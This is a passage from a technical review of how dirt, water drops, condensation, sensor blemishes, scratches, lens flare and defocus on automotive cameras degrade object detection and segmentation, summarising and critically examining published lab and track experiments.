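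The distance between the dirt and the lens matters even when both are real. For *CLP*, a 2026 dataset paper, Park, Choi and colleagues photographed scenes through contaminated glass plates that a 3D-printed holder kept 0, 1, 3 or 5 cm from a smartphone's lens. They then tested software for semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. The score is the IoU between the predicted and true regions, averaged over classes. The table gives the results for the model with the best average, which used DINOv2, a large pretrained network.

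| Distance from lens | Clean glass | Water drops | Mud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 53.3% | 56.0% | 40.2% |
| 1 cm | 52.9% | 53.8% | 35.9% |
| 3 cm | 52.4% | 54.5% | 31.7% |
| 5 cm | 53.2% | 55.0% | 24.2% |

Mud did much more damage 5 cm from the lens than against it, while distance hardly affected the results for water. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of focus, because a camera sees a larger area of a more distant plate, and so more of its mud. Park and colleagues also found that the position and coverage of the mud often affected image quality more than distance did. Still, the same muddy plate produced very different losses at different distances, so a limit measured on a screen about a metre away can't be applied to a cover glass or windscreen without a correction that nobody has yet measured.

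### Replacing the drawn dust with real dirt

Son and colleagues planned to spray dust onto a real camera and compare the results with those from the drawn dust. No such comparison appears to have been published by late 2026. Kim and colleagues criticised the 2023 test because it simulated both the dust and the driving scenes. Their rig kept the screen but put real water on the glass in front of the camera. The same rig would work for dust, but they left dust and mud to future research.

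One obstacle to repeating the bench test with real dust is that people can't easily apply the same layer twice. *Design and Performance Evaluation of a Dust Contamination Simulation Test Apparatus* (Gong, 2026) describes a programmable machine that deposits real dust on vehicle cameras in layers of uniform thickness. It is meant for durability and cleaning tests, but researchers could also use it to repeat the bench test with real dust at each level. If the object scores for real and drawn dust differed, they could use the difference at each level to correct the 10 percent figure for that camera.

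The closest recent test with real layers used cars on a track. *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation* (Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US road safety agency NHTSA, studied lasting damage and deposits that are hard to remove. The researchers prepared acrylic plates with five treatments, including shellac, tint, sandblasting and silicone sealant to imitate tree sap, each at three levels of severity. They put the plates in front of a camera with built-in object detection and drove towards a target car, both straight and in a slalom. They used satellite positioning to measure the true distance to the target.

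Most treatments did not change the greatest distance at which the camera detected the car. In three of the four manoeuvres, however, the camera failed to detect the car at any distance with light, medium or heavy shellac, nine failed trials in all. The lightest sealant also shortened the range considerably in the fast slalom. Stowe and colleagues point out that shellac and sealant distorted the image more than the other treatments did. A transparent layer can therefore stop detection completely, and opaque specks on a screen can't reproduce this type of failure. The plates had no coverage figures, and the test used a single car in an uncluttered setting, so the results neither confirm nor refute a limit of 10 percent.

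Stowe and colleagues then held the plates in front of the windscreen cameras of two production cars and checked whether the cars recognised lane markings at 35 mph. On one car, tint, sealant and shellac all greatly reduced recognition, but that car had missed the dashed left-hand line about 60 percent of the time even with nothing in front of the camera. The other car performed better overall, but it made fewer errors with heavy shellac than with light or medium shellac. The researchers had graded the shellac by the number of coats, and they noticed fewer air bubbles in the heaviest layer, so that layer may have distorted the view less. With only one run for each condition, chance could also explain some of the difference.

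## Laboratory tests with real water on the lens

Kim and colleagues put real water drops on the cover glass. The drops were out of focus and bent light as they would on a car, effects that dust drawn on a screen can't reproduce. They also varied the amount of water, the surface it sat on and the size of the people in the picture.

### One measured drop on two kinds of glass

Kim and colleagues used a pipette to place one drop of 1, 3, 5 or 10 microlitres of water at the centre of a flat cover glass 0.7 mm thick, then photographed a slanted edge one metre away through the glass. The glass was either bare (contact angle 66 degrees) or had a water-repelling coating (112.5 degrees).

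MTF50, a measure of sharpness, fell by about 10 percent with the smallest drops and by up to 80 percent with the largest. The loss was at most 20 percent on the coated glass but averaged more than 60 percent on the bare glass.

Drop width probably explains much of this. If each drop is shaped like part of a sphere, a 5-microlitre drop is 3.2 mm wide on the bare glass, wider than the 3 mm pupil in the earlier examples, but only 2.3 mm wide on the coated glass.

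Drop width doesn't fully explain the results. A 10-microlitre bead on the coated glass would be 2.9 mm wide, nearly as wide as the 5-microlitre drop on the bare glass, so it should have blurred the image almost as badly. Kim and colleagues found that beads of more than 5 microlitres slid off the upright coated glass, yet their results include a 10-microlitre bead. If that bead slipped away from the centre before the camera recorded it, the results would make the coating look more effective against large drops than it is.

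### People of five sizes

For the detection test, Kim and colleagues photographed groups of five people outdoors from 5 to 50 metres away and sorted the 2,000 pictures into five size classes. They showed the pictures on a monitor one metre from the camera, which filmed them through clean glass and then through a single drop of water. They used YOLOv8x, a large version of YOLOv8, as the detector and counted a box as a match if its IoU was at least 0.5.

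The largest people in the images filled about 40,000 pixels on average and the smallest about 565. If a standing person is two and a half times as tall as wide, these areas correspond to heights of roughly 316 and 38 pixels. Even through clean glass, the detector was less accurate for distant pedestrians, with an mAP of 0.74 for the smallest people compared with 0.989 for the largest.

Larger drops caused larger losses, and detection worsened more for people in the two smallest classes than for those in the two largest. On bare glass, mAP fell to 0 with drops of more than 3 microlitres, so a single drop less than half a centimetre wide was enough to stop this detector from finding anyone in the test pictures.

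The paper quotes several other figures for the loss, and it does not always give the conditions.

| Reported result | Glass | Water | People or objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| mAP of 0.989 | Clean | None | Largest people |
| mAP of 0.74 | Clean | None | Smallest people |
| mAP of 0 | Bare | One drop above 3 microlitres | People, size not specified |
| mAP of 0.12 | Not specified | "Significant contamination" | Smallest people |
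| Loss of up to 90% | Bare | Not specified | Small objects, according to the abstract |
| Loss of less than 60% | Coated | Not specified | Not specified |

The mAP of 0.12 most likely comes from bare glass with a drop of 3 microlitres or less. The fall from the clean score of 0.74 is 62 points, or 84 percent, and both figures exceed the 60 percent limit given for coated glass. Larger drops on bare glass reduced mAP to 0. However, the 0.12 appears in the paper alongside drops of more than 3 microlitres, which contradicts the zero if both values refer to bare glass.

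The reported loss of "up to 90 percent" is also hard to reconcile with the other results. Kim and colleagues define the loss as the clean mAP minus the mAP with water, and a score that starts at 0.74 can't fall by 0.90. If they meant a relative loss, the fall to 0 would be a loss of 100 percent, not 90. Their statement that the largest people were "relatively unaffected" can be true only for coated glass or small drops, unless the mAP of 0 excludes those people.

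The result for each combination of glass, drop and object size is more useful for setting a limit than the 90 percent figure. The zero result applies only to drops at the centre of the glass, where the pipette always placed them. A drop of the same size near the edge might affect only the kerb or the sky.

### Sprayed drops and four detectors

Kim and colleagues imitated rain by spraying water from 15 cm away in bursts of 0.05 ml. They graded the contamination as slight, moderate or severe, and measured what share of a 30 mm disc on the glass the drops covered. Each coverage figure is the average of five repeats.

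| Contamination | Water sprayed | Coated glass covered | Bare glass covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 0.1 ml | 12.9% | 22.3% |
| Moderate | 0.5 ml | 36.8% | 45.9% |
| Severe | 1.0 ml | 44.1% | 54.9% |

Increasing the amount of water tenfold increased the area covered by only 3.4 times on the coated glass and 2.5 times on the bare glass, because the drops merged. Above 1.25 millilitres, the merged drops generally slid down and carried others with them. "Severe" is therefore close to the most water this glass could hold while upright and still, and more rain might have cleared part of the view.

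The contaminated area alone did not determine how much the image degraded. Severe contamination of the coated glass and moderate contamination of the bare glass covered similar shares of the surface, 44 and 46 percent. Yet Kim and colleagues report that MTF50 fell almost to zero at the moderate and severe levels only for the bare glass. Drops were larger and irregular on the bare glass but stayed round on the coated glass. The researchers suggest that detection loss tends to be proportional to the contaminated area, but that rule needs testing before it is applied to a different surface.

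They then compared four detectors on 600 images from car cameras and police surveillance cameras. The images contained seven classes of object: people, cars, trucks, buses, bicycles, motorcycles and traffic lights. YOLOv8x and RTMDet find and classify objects in a single pass. DetectoRS first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them. DINO, which is a different network from DINOv2, is a transformer that uses information from the whole image.

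All four detectors lost mAP at every level of contamination. The losses were greatest at the severe level, and greater on bare glass than on coated glass. Kim and colleagues show each detector's losses only in a graph and do not say which detector performed best. Their results make it unlikely that the problem is limited to one design. But all four detectors were trained on the same COCO photographs, so the comparison can't show whether training on wet images would help one design more than another.

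Mean average precision over seven classes also hides the most important differences. A traffic light is usually much smaller in the image than a bus, and the single-drop test suggests that it would disappear earlier. Scoring the same pictures by class and size could show whether it did.

### From a monitor to a road

Placing a monitor one metre from the camera is less of a problem for real drops than for drawn dust. If the cover glass is 5 mm from the lens opening, refocusing from the distant road to the monitor changes the size of a drop's blur by only about half a percent, because the drop is far out of focus in both cases.

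On a road, a drop on the lens mixes light from the wider surroundings into the image. In the laboratory, it mixed in light from two halogen lamps that Kim and colleagues had placed beside the camera to imitate headlights and street lamps. In the sharpness test, halogen lamps turned parts of the image yellow. In the spray test, drops on the coated glass changed the colour of the whole image, while drops on the bare glass mainly blurred parts of it. The coating might therefore help less at night, when headlights move across the view, than it did under two fixed lamps.

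The bare glass in Kim and colleagues' tests counts as hydrophilic because its contact angle is below 90 degrees, but water still formed distinct drops on it. On a surface that attracts water strongly enough, drops flatten and join into a film, and an even film bends light very little. Konica Minolta's *High-durability hydrophilic coating technology for lens surfaces* describes a product that uses this effect to keep cameras free of drops in the rain. Kim and colleagues' results are evidence against leaving this glass bare, but they do not show that a water-repelling coating is better than a strongly water-attracting one.

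Two of the eight researchers worked for Microsystems, a South Korean company that researches drops on lenses. One of them also worked on *Deep Learning-Based Multiple Droplet Contamination Detector for Vision Systems* (2024), which describes software that detects drops in camera images. The paper on droplet contamination discloses their employment and ends by stressing the need for effective cleaning, a conclusion that suits a company in this field. This is no reason to reject the measurements, but it would be valuable for a group without such an interest to repeat them, especially the zero result for bare glass.

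The drops in these tests also did not move. On a moving car, new drops keep landing while the air pushes the old ones across the lens, so a pedestrian hidden in one frame may be visible in the next.

### Rain as a moving car meets it

The amount of rain that hits a forward-facing camera cover depends on the car's speed, because the cover is nearly upright and moves into the drops. Rain gauges measure only how much water falls on level ground. Pao, Li and Agelin-Chaab (2022), in *Wind-Driven Rain Effects on Automotive Camera and LiDAR Performances*, call the amount that reaches the cover the perceived rain intensity. They set it at 1.4 times the natural intensity at 50 km/h, 4 times at 75 km/h and 10 times at 100 km/h.

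The ratios rise sevenfold between 50 and 100 km/h, which is more than simple geometry implies. An upright surface that moves twice as fast sweeps through twice as much air, so it should meet about twice as many drops. If the ratios are too high, the experiment put too much water on the camera at motorway speed. *A Multivariable Model for Predicting Automotive LiDAR Visibility Under Driving-In-Rain Conditions* (2026) explains that the group later measured rain with instruments on a moving vehicle and used the data to set its wind tunnel conditions.

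In the 2022 test, water fell from a height into a small wind tunnel, where the air broke up the drops and carried them towards the camera. A laser instrument counted the drops and measured their size and speed. The table gives the perceived intensity in millimetres per hour for each of the nine conditions.

| Driving speed | Light rain | Moderate rain | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 5.7 | 17.4 | 32.7 |
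| 75 km/h | 15.2 | 33.1 | 107.6 |
| 100 km/h | 33.5 | 106.5 | 194.4 |

This design helps to separate the effect of speed from that of the amount of water. Heavy rain at 50 km/h, moderate rain at 75 km/h and light rain at 100 km/h all expose the camera to about 33 millimetres of water per hour, so the amount of water can't explain any differences between the images from these three conditions.

Pao and colleagues used a camera with a 140-degree view and a resolution of only 640 by 480 pixels. It sat behind an uncoated acrylic cover with a contact angle of 62 degrees, close to that of Kim and colleagues' bare glass. Pao and colleagues divided each frame into a 9-by-7 grid and used a neural network made for microscope images to classify each box as in focus or out of focus. Their score is the share of boxes in focus.

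Without rain, the whole frame was in focus. Most boxes stayed sharp in light rain at 50 km/h, but only small areas did in heavy rain at 100 km/h. More rain and higher speed both made the image worse. The paper reports that when the perceived intensity stayed the same, perception improved at higher speed because the signal recovered faster. However, the researchers suspected that this effect was small for the camera, since drops on the acrylic moved only a short distance between frames compared with the camera's wide view.

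Large drops blurred the image more where they sat but left clear gaps, while many small drops reduced contrast over a larger area. Pao and colleagues did not judge which was worse, because that depends on what the software needs from the image. In their example of small drops on the cover, from heavy rain at 100 km/h, the falling drops averaged 1.46 mm, nearly twice the 0.79 mm in their example of large drops. The size of raindrops in the air is therefore a poor guide to their size on the glass, perhaps because they break up or merge when they land.

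Wind can't reproduce the force of raindrops hitting a fast-moving car. The drops reached the camera at 25 to 32 km/h in every condition, while a car travelling at 100 km/h hits them at more than 100 km/h. For drops of the same size, the impact on the car has at least ten times the energy, so real drops may splash and spread much more. To solve this, Pao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Drive-Thru Climate Tunnel*, proposed driving a vehicle through an enclosed section of controlled rain. They built a scale model of the tunnel, with cameras and lidar on a model car.

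### From image focus to object detection

The 2022 test did not include an object detector, and a blurred box in the grid matters only if it contains something the car needs to detect. In *Perceived Rain Dynamics on Hydrophilic/Hydrophobic Lens Surfaces* (2024), Pao, Li and Agelin-Chaab tested detection through water-attracting and water-repelling lens surfaces in artificial driving rain. Kim and colleagues point out that the only target in that test was one stop sign.

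Results for a single stop sign may not apply to other objects, because stop signs have a distinctive shape and strong colours, and many pictures of them are available for training. A detector might keep finding the sign through drops that would hide a pedestrian in dark clothes. Testing the sign at only one size and position also can't show how the loss in detection changes with distance, which was one of the clearest effects in the still-drop test. Such an experiment can compare two lens surfaces for that sign, but it can't establish a general failure threshold for cameras.

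The group then moved to a full-size facility, the climatic wind tunnel at Ontario Tech University in Canada. Li, Pao and colleagues (2024) describe a rain system for the tunnel in *An Investigation of ADAS Camera Performance Degradation Using a Realistic Rain Simulation*. They argue that ordinary spray nozzles break water into unrealistically fine drops. Their system adjusts the rain intensity and the range of drop sizes to match the driving speed, and they present sample results for image quality and object detection.

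Tests with real water can be less realistic than digital simulation. *A Comparative Study on the Machine Vision Realism of Rainfall Simulation Methods*, by Chen, Xia and colleagues, uses real rainfall as the benchmark for measures of image quality and object detection. Digital simulation came closest to real rainfall overall, ahead of artificial rain produced on site.

Large rain facilities also make it harder to tell whether a loss in detection comes from water on the lens or rain in the air. In *Challenges in Object Detection Under Rainy Weather Conditions*, Hasirlioglu and Riener (2019) kept their camera dry, outside the artificial rain, and pointed it at a dummy car 10 metres away. Very heavy rain of 100 millimetres per hour still lowered the classification score from 0.89 to 0.70 and shifted the bounding box by 13 pixels. The software is old and the result comes from one target, but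 it shows that rain in the air can impair detection by itself. A full-size rain test should therefore include a run with a dry lens, so that researchers can subtract this loss.

*Effect of Adherent Rain on Vision-Based Object Detection Algorithms* compares images of real rain recorded through a windscreen with clear images recorded just after each wipe. Both images include rain in the air, so the difference comes mainly from the drops on the glass. The method is less reliable in traffic because other vehicles move in the time between the two images.

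### The best surface for a camera may not suit lidar

Much of the Ontario group's later work concerns lidar. *Investigating Automotive Sensor Perception in Rain* (Li, Pao and colleagues) compared two types of lidar. *Driving in the Rain* (Pao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that water-attracting surfaces worked better for lidar in driving rain than water-repelling ones. The 2026 model draws on tests of more than 35 cover materials.

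Kim and colleagues found the reverse for a camera, at least with still drops. The two results are compatible because a lidar sends out narrow laser beams and measures what returns, whereas a camera needs a sharp picture. If a manufacturer puts both sensors behind one cover, a coating chosen from lidar tests could make the camera perform worse. Neither group has published a test of one cover with both a lidar and a modern object detector behind it.

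### Soiling a lens the same way twice

Dust and mud are harder to apply in repeatable amounts than water from a pipette. Scheiber's German diploma thesis, *Verschmutzungseinfluss auf kamerabasierte Fahrfunktionen* (2024), adapts a method from the official test for headlamp cleaners, which measures how much light gets through a layer of standard dirt.

Most of Scheiber's test dust was the headlamp mixture of silica sand, carbon dust and salt, and the remaining fifth was powdered egg. The procedure used simple equipment:

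1. Clean and degrease an acrylic plate with alcohol.
2. Spray one burst of water from half a metre away.
3. Tap dry dust onto the wet plate through a sieve with holes of 150 micrometres.
4. Stand the plate up so that loose dust falls off, then spray it once more.
5. Let it dry for about an hour, and repeat from the second step for each further layer.

Scheiber prepared five plates with one to five layers of dirt and measured the light through each with a light meter. Each added layer reduced the light by nearly the same amount. Spraying a ready-made mixture of water and dirt had not given an even coating.

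Scheiber tested the plates by mounting them in front of the camera of a small two-wheeled robot. A neural network classified each image as "free" or "blocked", and the robot turned left after a "blocked" result. The network was trained on 612 images, including some taken through dirty plates. The robot drove among toy cars and building bricks for 15 minutes with each plate.

| Layers of dust | Behaviour of the robot |
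|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | No collisions and no visible problem |
| 2 | No collisions, but slightly hesitant |
| 3 | No collisions, but eight needless turns on a clear path |
| 4 | Two collisions, and needless turns on almost every clear stretch |
| 5 | Constant collisions, driving mostly in circles |

The robot raised false alarms before it began missing obstacles. With three layers, it still avoided every object but often treated an empty floor as blocked. A test that counted only missed objects would have shown no fault until the fourth layer. A car with the same problem could brake for an obstacle that isn't there, so dirty-lens tests should report false detections as well as recall.

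The robot's limit of three layers does not apply to cars, because its network was small and did not draw boxes around objects. Scheiber also made only one plate for each level, so a second plate with three layers might give a different result. Testing several plates per level would show how repeatable the method is.

The light meter also measures light that scatters as it passes through the dust, and this scattered light lowers the contrast of a camera image. Two plates could therefore pass the same amount of light but produce very different images. Measuring contrast through each plate with the camera itself would solve this problem. Scheiber suggests printing the dirt patterns on film, which would make them easier to reproduce but would lose the thickness and texture of real dust.

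Park and colleagues made a new contamination pattern for each scene by splashing wet soil on a glass plate, spraying it with water or holding it in steam. This gives more variety than five standard plates, but nobody can recreate a particular splash. It also makes the types of contamination hard to compare, because each scene received only one of them. The model using DINOv2 scored higher with water drops than with clean glass, probably because the scenes with water drops were easier.

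Subject to that caution, the same model did surprisingly badly with condensation. It scored 40.3 percent when the glass was against the lens, almost exactly its score with mud. With the glass 5 cm away, it scored 39.3 percent, while its score with mud fell much further. Condensation blurs a wide area without completely hiding any part of the scene, so a test that measures only opaque coverage could miss it.

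Mohammadian, Sarayloo and colleagues (2020), in *Prevention of Snow Accretion on Camera Lenses of Autonomous Vehicles*, found that snow became stickier when about 28 percent of it was liquid water, and that it built up on the lens and caused a significant loss of visibility. High wind speeds made the blockage worse. A repeatable snow test therefore has to control the snow's wetness and the wind speed as well as the amount of snowfall.

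## Studies of scratched, blemished and worn optics

A washer can remove mud and water, but not dust sealed inside the camera, a scratch in the cover glass or the fine pitting of an old windscreen. Researchers have tested detectors with simulated dust on the image sensor and with real scratches on a camera cover. Much of the evidence on general wear is indirect, coming from tests of lens flare and blur, which also have other causes.

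### Dust sealed inside the camera

Factories assemble cameras in clean rooms, but a particle occasionally sticks to the image sensor and leaves a dark spot, called a blemish, in every image. In *Impact of Blemish Artefacts on Object Detection Models in Autonomous Driving* (2024), Augustine, Schwab and colleagues asked how large and dark a blemish has to be before the factory should scrap the camera. Three of the five researchers worked for Valeo.

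Cameras with blemishes are too rare to supply a test set, so the researchers drew blemishes on clean road images:

new pixel = old pixel × (1 − f), where f = Q × exp(−(r²/2)^P)

Here r is the distance from the blemish's centre, scaled to its size. Q, which they call the intensity, is the share of brightness lost at the centre, and P determines how abruptly the spot ends. With a Q of 0.9, a central pixel falls from 100 to 10. At r = 2, the pixel is back to 88 if P is 1, which gives a bell-shaped shadow, and to 100 if P is 5, which gives a dark disc with a firm edge. (The paper gives P = 0 for the bell shape, but the printed formula produces it at P = 1.)

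This type of overlay suits dust on the sensor better than dirt on the outer glass, because a particle on the sensor is almost in focus and so casts a small, dark shadow.

Augustine and colleagues compared only one synthetic blemish with a real one. They counted the pixels in four brightness bands, and the difference was not statistically significant, but the synthetic blemish had more pixels in every band, 89 in total compared with 72. The bands covered only brightness values from 151 to 170. If 170 was close to the background brightness, the real blemish darkened the image by about 11 percent, so the comparison does not validate the much darker blemishes that caused most of the harm.

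### Blemishes on objects and at random

Augustine and colleagues trained YOLOv5m, a medium-sized detector, on 70,000 clean images from BDD100K, a large collection of American driving scenes. They left blemishes out of the training so that the detector could not learn to ignore them. On clean images it found 69 percent of the cars and 49 percent of the pedestrians.

In the stress test, the researchers placed a blemish inside the ground-truth bounding box of every object, varying its diameter from 5 to 50 pixels and its intensity from 0.1 to 0.9. Blemishes up to 10 pixels wide made no noticeable difference. At an intensity of 0.9, the share of missed objects rose by as much as 12.8 percentage points. For cars, the researchers equate this to a rise from about 30 to 43 percent. For the largest quarter of objects, those covering more than 2,947 pixels, even the widest and darkest blemishes changed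 the results by no more than 1 percent.

In the coverage test, the researchers scattered blemishes with an intensity of 0.9 over the image until the blemishes covered a chosen share of it. They repeated the test ten times at each coverage level.

| Share of image covered | Increase in missed objects | Loss of mAP50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.23–0.25% | 0–0.11% |
| 0.1% | 0–0.34% | 0.11–0.21% |
| 1% | 0.4–1.2% | 0–0.31% |

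One percent of a 1280 by 720 image is 9,216 pixels, enough for 29 blemishes that are each 20 pixels wide. A camera with that many blemishes would be in very poor condition, but the detector missed only about one more object in a hundred at this level. The paper's worked example gives this area as 0.01 percent of the image. The error is probably confined to the example, because if every level were a hundred times higher than stated, the highest would cover the whole image.

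The two tests differ mainly in position, since most randomly placed blemishes miss the objects altogether.

### From test results to a factory limit

Augustine and colleagues used a change of about 1 percent in mAP50 or missed objects as a guide to what is tolerable, and derived critical values for each object size. The last column gives the chance that a randomly placed blemish falls on an object of that size when there are as many blemishes as objects.

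| Object's area in pixels | Critical diameter | Critical intensity | Chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–304 | 20 pixels | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 304–811 | 20 pixels | 0.3 | 0.2% |
| 811–2,947 | 20 pixels | 0.3 | 0.7% |
| Over 2,947 | 50 pixels | 0.9 | 11.3% |

The values in the bottom row describe the largest and darkest blemish tested, so they do not mark a point of failure. In the top row, a blemish 20 pixels wide has an area of 314 pixels, enough to cover the whole object.

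For all objects, the critical diameter was 20 pixels. The critical intensity was 0.3 when measured by mAP50, but only 0.1 when measured by missed objects. A faint blemish may push some object scores below the confidence threshold without changing their ranking much, so mAP50 barely changes. A factory that relied on mAP50 alone would therefore accept cameras that miss more objects.

The researchers propose multiplying the chance of a hit by the share of objects in each size group and the severity of a miss. They treat missing a nearby object as more severe than missing a distant one. This is reasonable in a car park, but on a fast road the car has to detect pedestrians while they are still small in the image. The researchers leave the final limit to quality engineers, who also have to consider how many cameras the factory can afford to scrap.

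The chance of a blemish covering an object in a single frame also understates the risk over a camera's life. Augustine and colleagues calculated that the chance of blemishes covering all 19 objects in a typical frame is about 1 in 10¹⁸. But a crash requires only one hidden pedestrian, and many pedestrians will pass behind the same blemish over years of driving. The calculation also treated blemishes as points, although a wide blemish can overlap a small object without being centred on it.

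A limit of 20 pixels does not apply directly to another camera. In a camera with the same field of view but an image 3,840 pixels wide instead of 1,280, a blemish that hides the same part of the road is 60 pixels wide. A limit expressed as an angle or a share of the image width would be easier to transfer. The difference between the stress and coverage tests supports stricter limits around the horizon, where distant road users appear, than in the sky.

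### Real scratches in front of a camera

Most scratch experiments, including those by Ceccarelli and Secci and by Kumar and colleagues, have used pictures of scratches pasted onto camera images, which add lines but no glare. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) engraved real covers. They were studying sabotage, so they designed the scratches to make software misjudge a vehicle's distance.

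They first simulated the scratches on 892 nuScenes frames, using three detectors that place three-dimensional boxes around objects from a single camera image. The designed scratches changed the estimated distance by up to 8.5 percent, while random scratches changed it by no more than 1.3 percent on average. The detectors also missed some vehicles they had found in the clean images, 5 to 8 percent by day and less than 1 percent at night. An accidental scratch would probably do less harm, but the distance results do not show how many vehicles it would make a detector miss.

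For the physical test, He and colleagues filmed a white SUV with two synchronised cameras, one behind a clean cover and one behind a scratched one. By day, the detector found the stationary SUV through both covers at every angle of light. At night, with the headlights pointing almost straight at the cameras, its miss rate was 100 percent through the scratched cover and 6.1 percent through the clean one. The headlights and the streak together saturated the image around the car. High beams had the same effect on both cameras, so the scratch made ordinary headlights as harmful as high beams in this test. Acrylic and glass covers gave similar results.

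The simulation had predicted almost no lost vehicle detections at night, probably because it did not reproduce this saturation. Scratch tests therefore need a real lamp shining into a real camera. A scratched cover could pass a test in soft daylight and still fail when facing oncoming headlights.

He and colleagues also varied the simulated streaks and used a different network to estimate the distance to the vehicle. Doubling a streak's width raised the distance error from 10.4 to 12.8 percent, and making it four times as bright raised the error to 13.3 percent. These figures measure errors in estimated distance, not whether a detector finds the vehicle, and a streak's width is not the width of the scratch. None of these experiments measured how two-dimensional detection changes with the depth, width or density of real scratches, so their results can't be used to set a maximum tolerable scratch.

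They also did not test stone chips or the haze that worn wipers leave on a windscreen. Stowe and colleagues put sandblasted plates in front of a camera, which is closer to a worn windscreen, but the complete failures they reported occurred with shellac. A sandblasted surface scatters light in many directions, while a single scratch concentrates it in a streak. A worn windscreen might therefore reduce contrast less than a single scratch would, but over a larger part of the image.

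### Lens flare as a proxy for scratches

Scratches scatter light from lamps and the sun into the image, so tests on images with lens flare give some idea of how scratches harm detection. In *A Reference-Free Lens-Flare-Aware Detector for Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Willems and colleagues (2026) added flare to the BDD100K validation images, with one flare in each daytime image and up to six in each nighttime image. They made six versions of each image, 60,000 in total. Their main detector was YOLOv5m, trained on clean BDD100K images, and they counted a detection as correct if its box had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the labelled box.

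They do not report AP for the same images without flare. The blemish study used the same type of detector, dataset and IoU threshold, so the table puts its clean AP values beside those with flare as a rough comparison.

| Class | Clean images | Images with flare |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Traffic sign | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Truck | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Bus | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Traffic light | 0.57 | 0.52 |
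| Pedestrian | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Bicycle | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Rider | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Motorcycle | 0.40 | 0.28 |

The two groups trained their detectors separately and tested them on different sets of images, so flare may not account for the whole gap.

Other results from Ma and colleagues make a loss of between 4 and 20 AP points plausible for cars with this collection of flares, but the true figure is uncertain. Software that removes flare raised AP from 0.641 to 0.680, so flare had lowered AP by at least about 4 points, unless the restored images were easier than the same scenes without flare. Three newer YOLO models and RT-DETR, all trained on COCO, scored about 0.46 with flare and between 0.66 and 0.68 on ordinary BDD100K images. This gap of roughly 20 points is partly due to differences between the two sets of images.

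Flare can cause false detections as well as hide objects. At night, a detector may mistake two bright spots for a pair of headlights. Ma and colleagues also found that how much the pixel values changed was a poor predictor of how much a detector's confidence changed, because the effect depended on where the flare fell and on the object behind it.

One study used a small network to estimate how badly flare affected each candidate box, then adjusted the box's score. This raised AP for cars only from 0.643 to 0.653. It took 19 milliseconds per image, compared with about 190 for removing the flare, and avoided the danger of erasing traffic lights, which removal sometimes did. However, adjusting scores can't recover an object if the detector proposed no box for it.

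These losses don't directly measure the losses that scratches would cause. Some of the flare patterns come from reflections that an undamaged lens also produces. Ma and colleagues placed the flares at random, but real flare spreads from a lamp and so tends to cover the car or traffic light the lamp belongs to. Random placement may therefore understate how much flare impairs the detection of oncoming vehicles. On the other hand, every test image had flare, while a scratched camera produces strong flare only when a bright light reaches the scratch.

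### Loss of sharpness as a proxy for wear

Wear can also make an image less sharp. Researchers usually study this by putting the camera slightly out of focus, which can also happen when age or temperature shifts the lens relative to the sensor. *Analysis of the Impact of Lens Blur on Safety-Critical Automotive Object Detection* (Molloy, Müller and colleagues, 2024) tested six detectors on images of pedestrians and cars up to 100 metres away, with different amounts of defocus. Detection worsened more for small objects than for large ones, and some detectors tolerated blur better than others.

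The study also found a much more complicated relationship between blur and detection than earlier work had suggested. A real lens blurs some parts of the image more than others. Its surface of sharpest focus is curved, so moving the sensor can blur the centre while sharpening the edges. Different colours come into focus at slightly different distances, and astigmatism blurs lines in one direction more than in another. Müller, Braun and Keuper (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations to Image Classification and Object Detection*, criticise common robustness tests for ignoring these different shapes of blur.

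Pandey, Kühn and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect of age-induced defocus on object detection performance*, modified an automotive camera so they could move its sensor relative to the lens. They photographed a still scene of people, bicycles and cars from 100 metres down to 2 metres, with nine sensor positions between +30 and −50 micrometres at each distance. At f/2, a focus error of 50 micrometres would spread each point of light into a disc 25 micrometres wide, or about eight pixels if each pixel is 3 micrometres wide.

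| Distance | Result |
|---|---|
| Up to 40 m | Small and large models performed well despite defocus |
| 60 m | Acceptable performance with slight defocus |
| Beyond 60 m | Recall below 0.5 |
| 100 m | One object detected, or none |

Precision stayed near 1.0 for several models, so blur mostly caused missed objects and rarely caused false detections. Distant objects are hard to detect even in a sharp image, so the very low recall at 100 metres cannot be attributed to defocus alone.

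Ordinary ageing may cause less blur than the most severe settings in that test. Pandey, Kühn and colleagues also aged cameras artificially for 2,000 cycles. Their focus shifted, apparently because the sensor had moved forward, but every camera kept more than half its contrast at the level of detail they measured.

Sharpness alone is a weak basis for inspecting worn glass. *An investigation into the performance and robustness of intelligent transportation system infrastructure* (Molloy, 2026) found a significant correlation between sharpness and detection using a realistic model of lens blur. But *Information Capacity as a Predictor of Perception Performance* (Geever, Brophy et al., 2026) varied contrast as well as blur on a simulated chart of people and cars, and found that MTF50, a measure of sharpness, predicted detection accuracy poorly. Shannon information capacity, an estimate of how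 many bits of information each pixel can carry, was a better predictor. For the detector YOLOv10m, it shared 1.66 bits of information with detection accuracy, compared with 0.49 for MTF50. Accuracy stayed fairly constant above a capacity of 0.25 bits per pixel.

This result matters for pitted windscreens because an even haze can lower contrast without changing MTF50. Information capacity might reveal damage that a sharpness test misses, but the 0.25 figure comes from a simulated chart and would need checking with real worn glass. Defocus is also an imperfect model of a scratch because it blurs all the light from each point, while a scratch affects only a small part of it.

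### Defects that stay in the same place

Unlike mud, a blemish stays at the same pixels for the life of the camera, so a factory can map it by photographing an evenly lit white surface. If the map shows a 30 percent loss of light at one pixel, software can divide that pixel's value by 0.7. As with dirt on the lens, this correction amplifies the noise in very dark spots. Where no light gets through, the software can only mark the area as blind and rely on another sensor.

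A scratch is harder to map because the streak it causes moves and changes with the light. In the tests by He and colleagues, the scratched lens gave a normal image until a bright source lit the damaged area. Mapping a scratch would therefore require moving a small, bright lamp across the camera's view and recording the streaks at each position.

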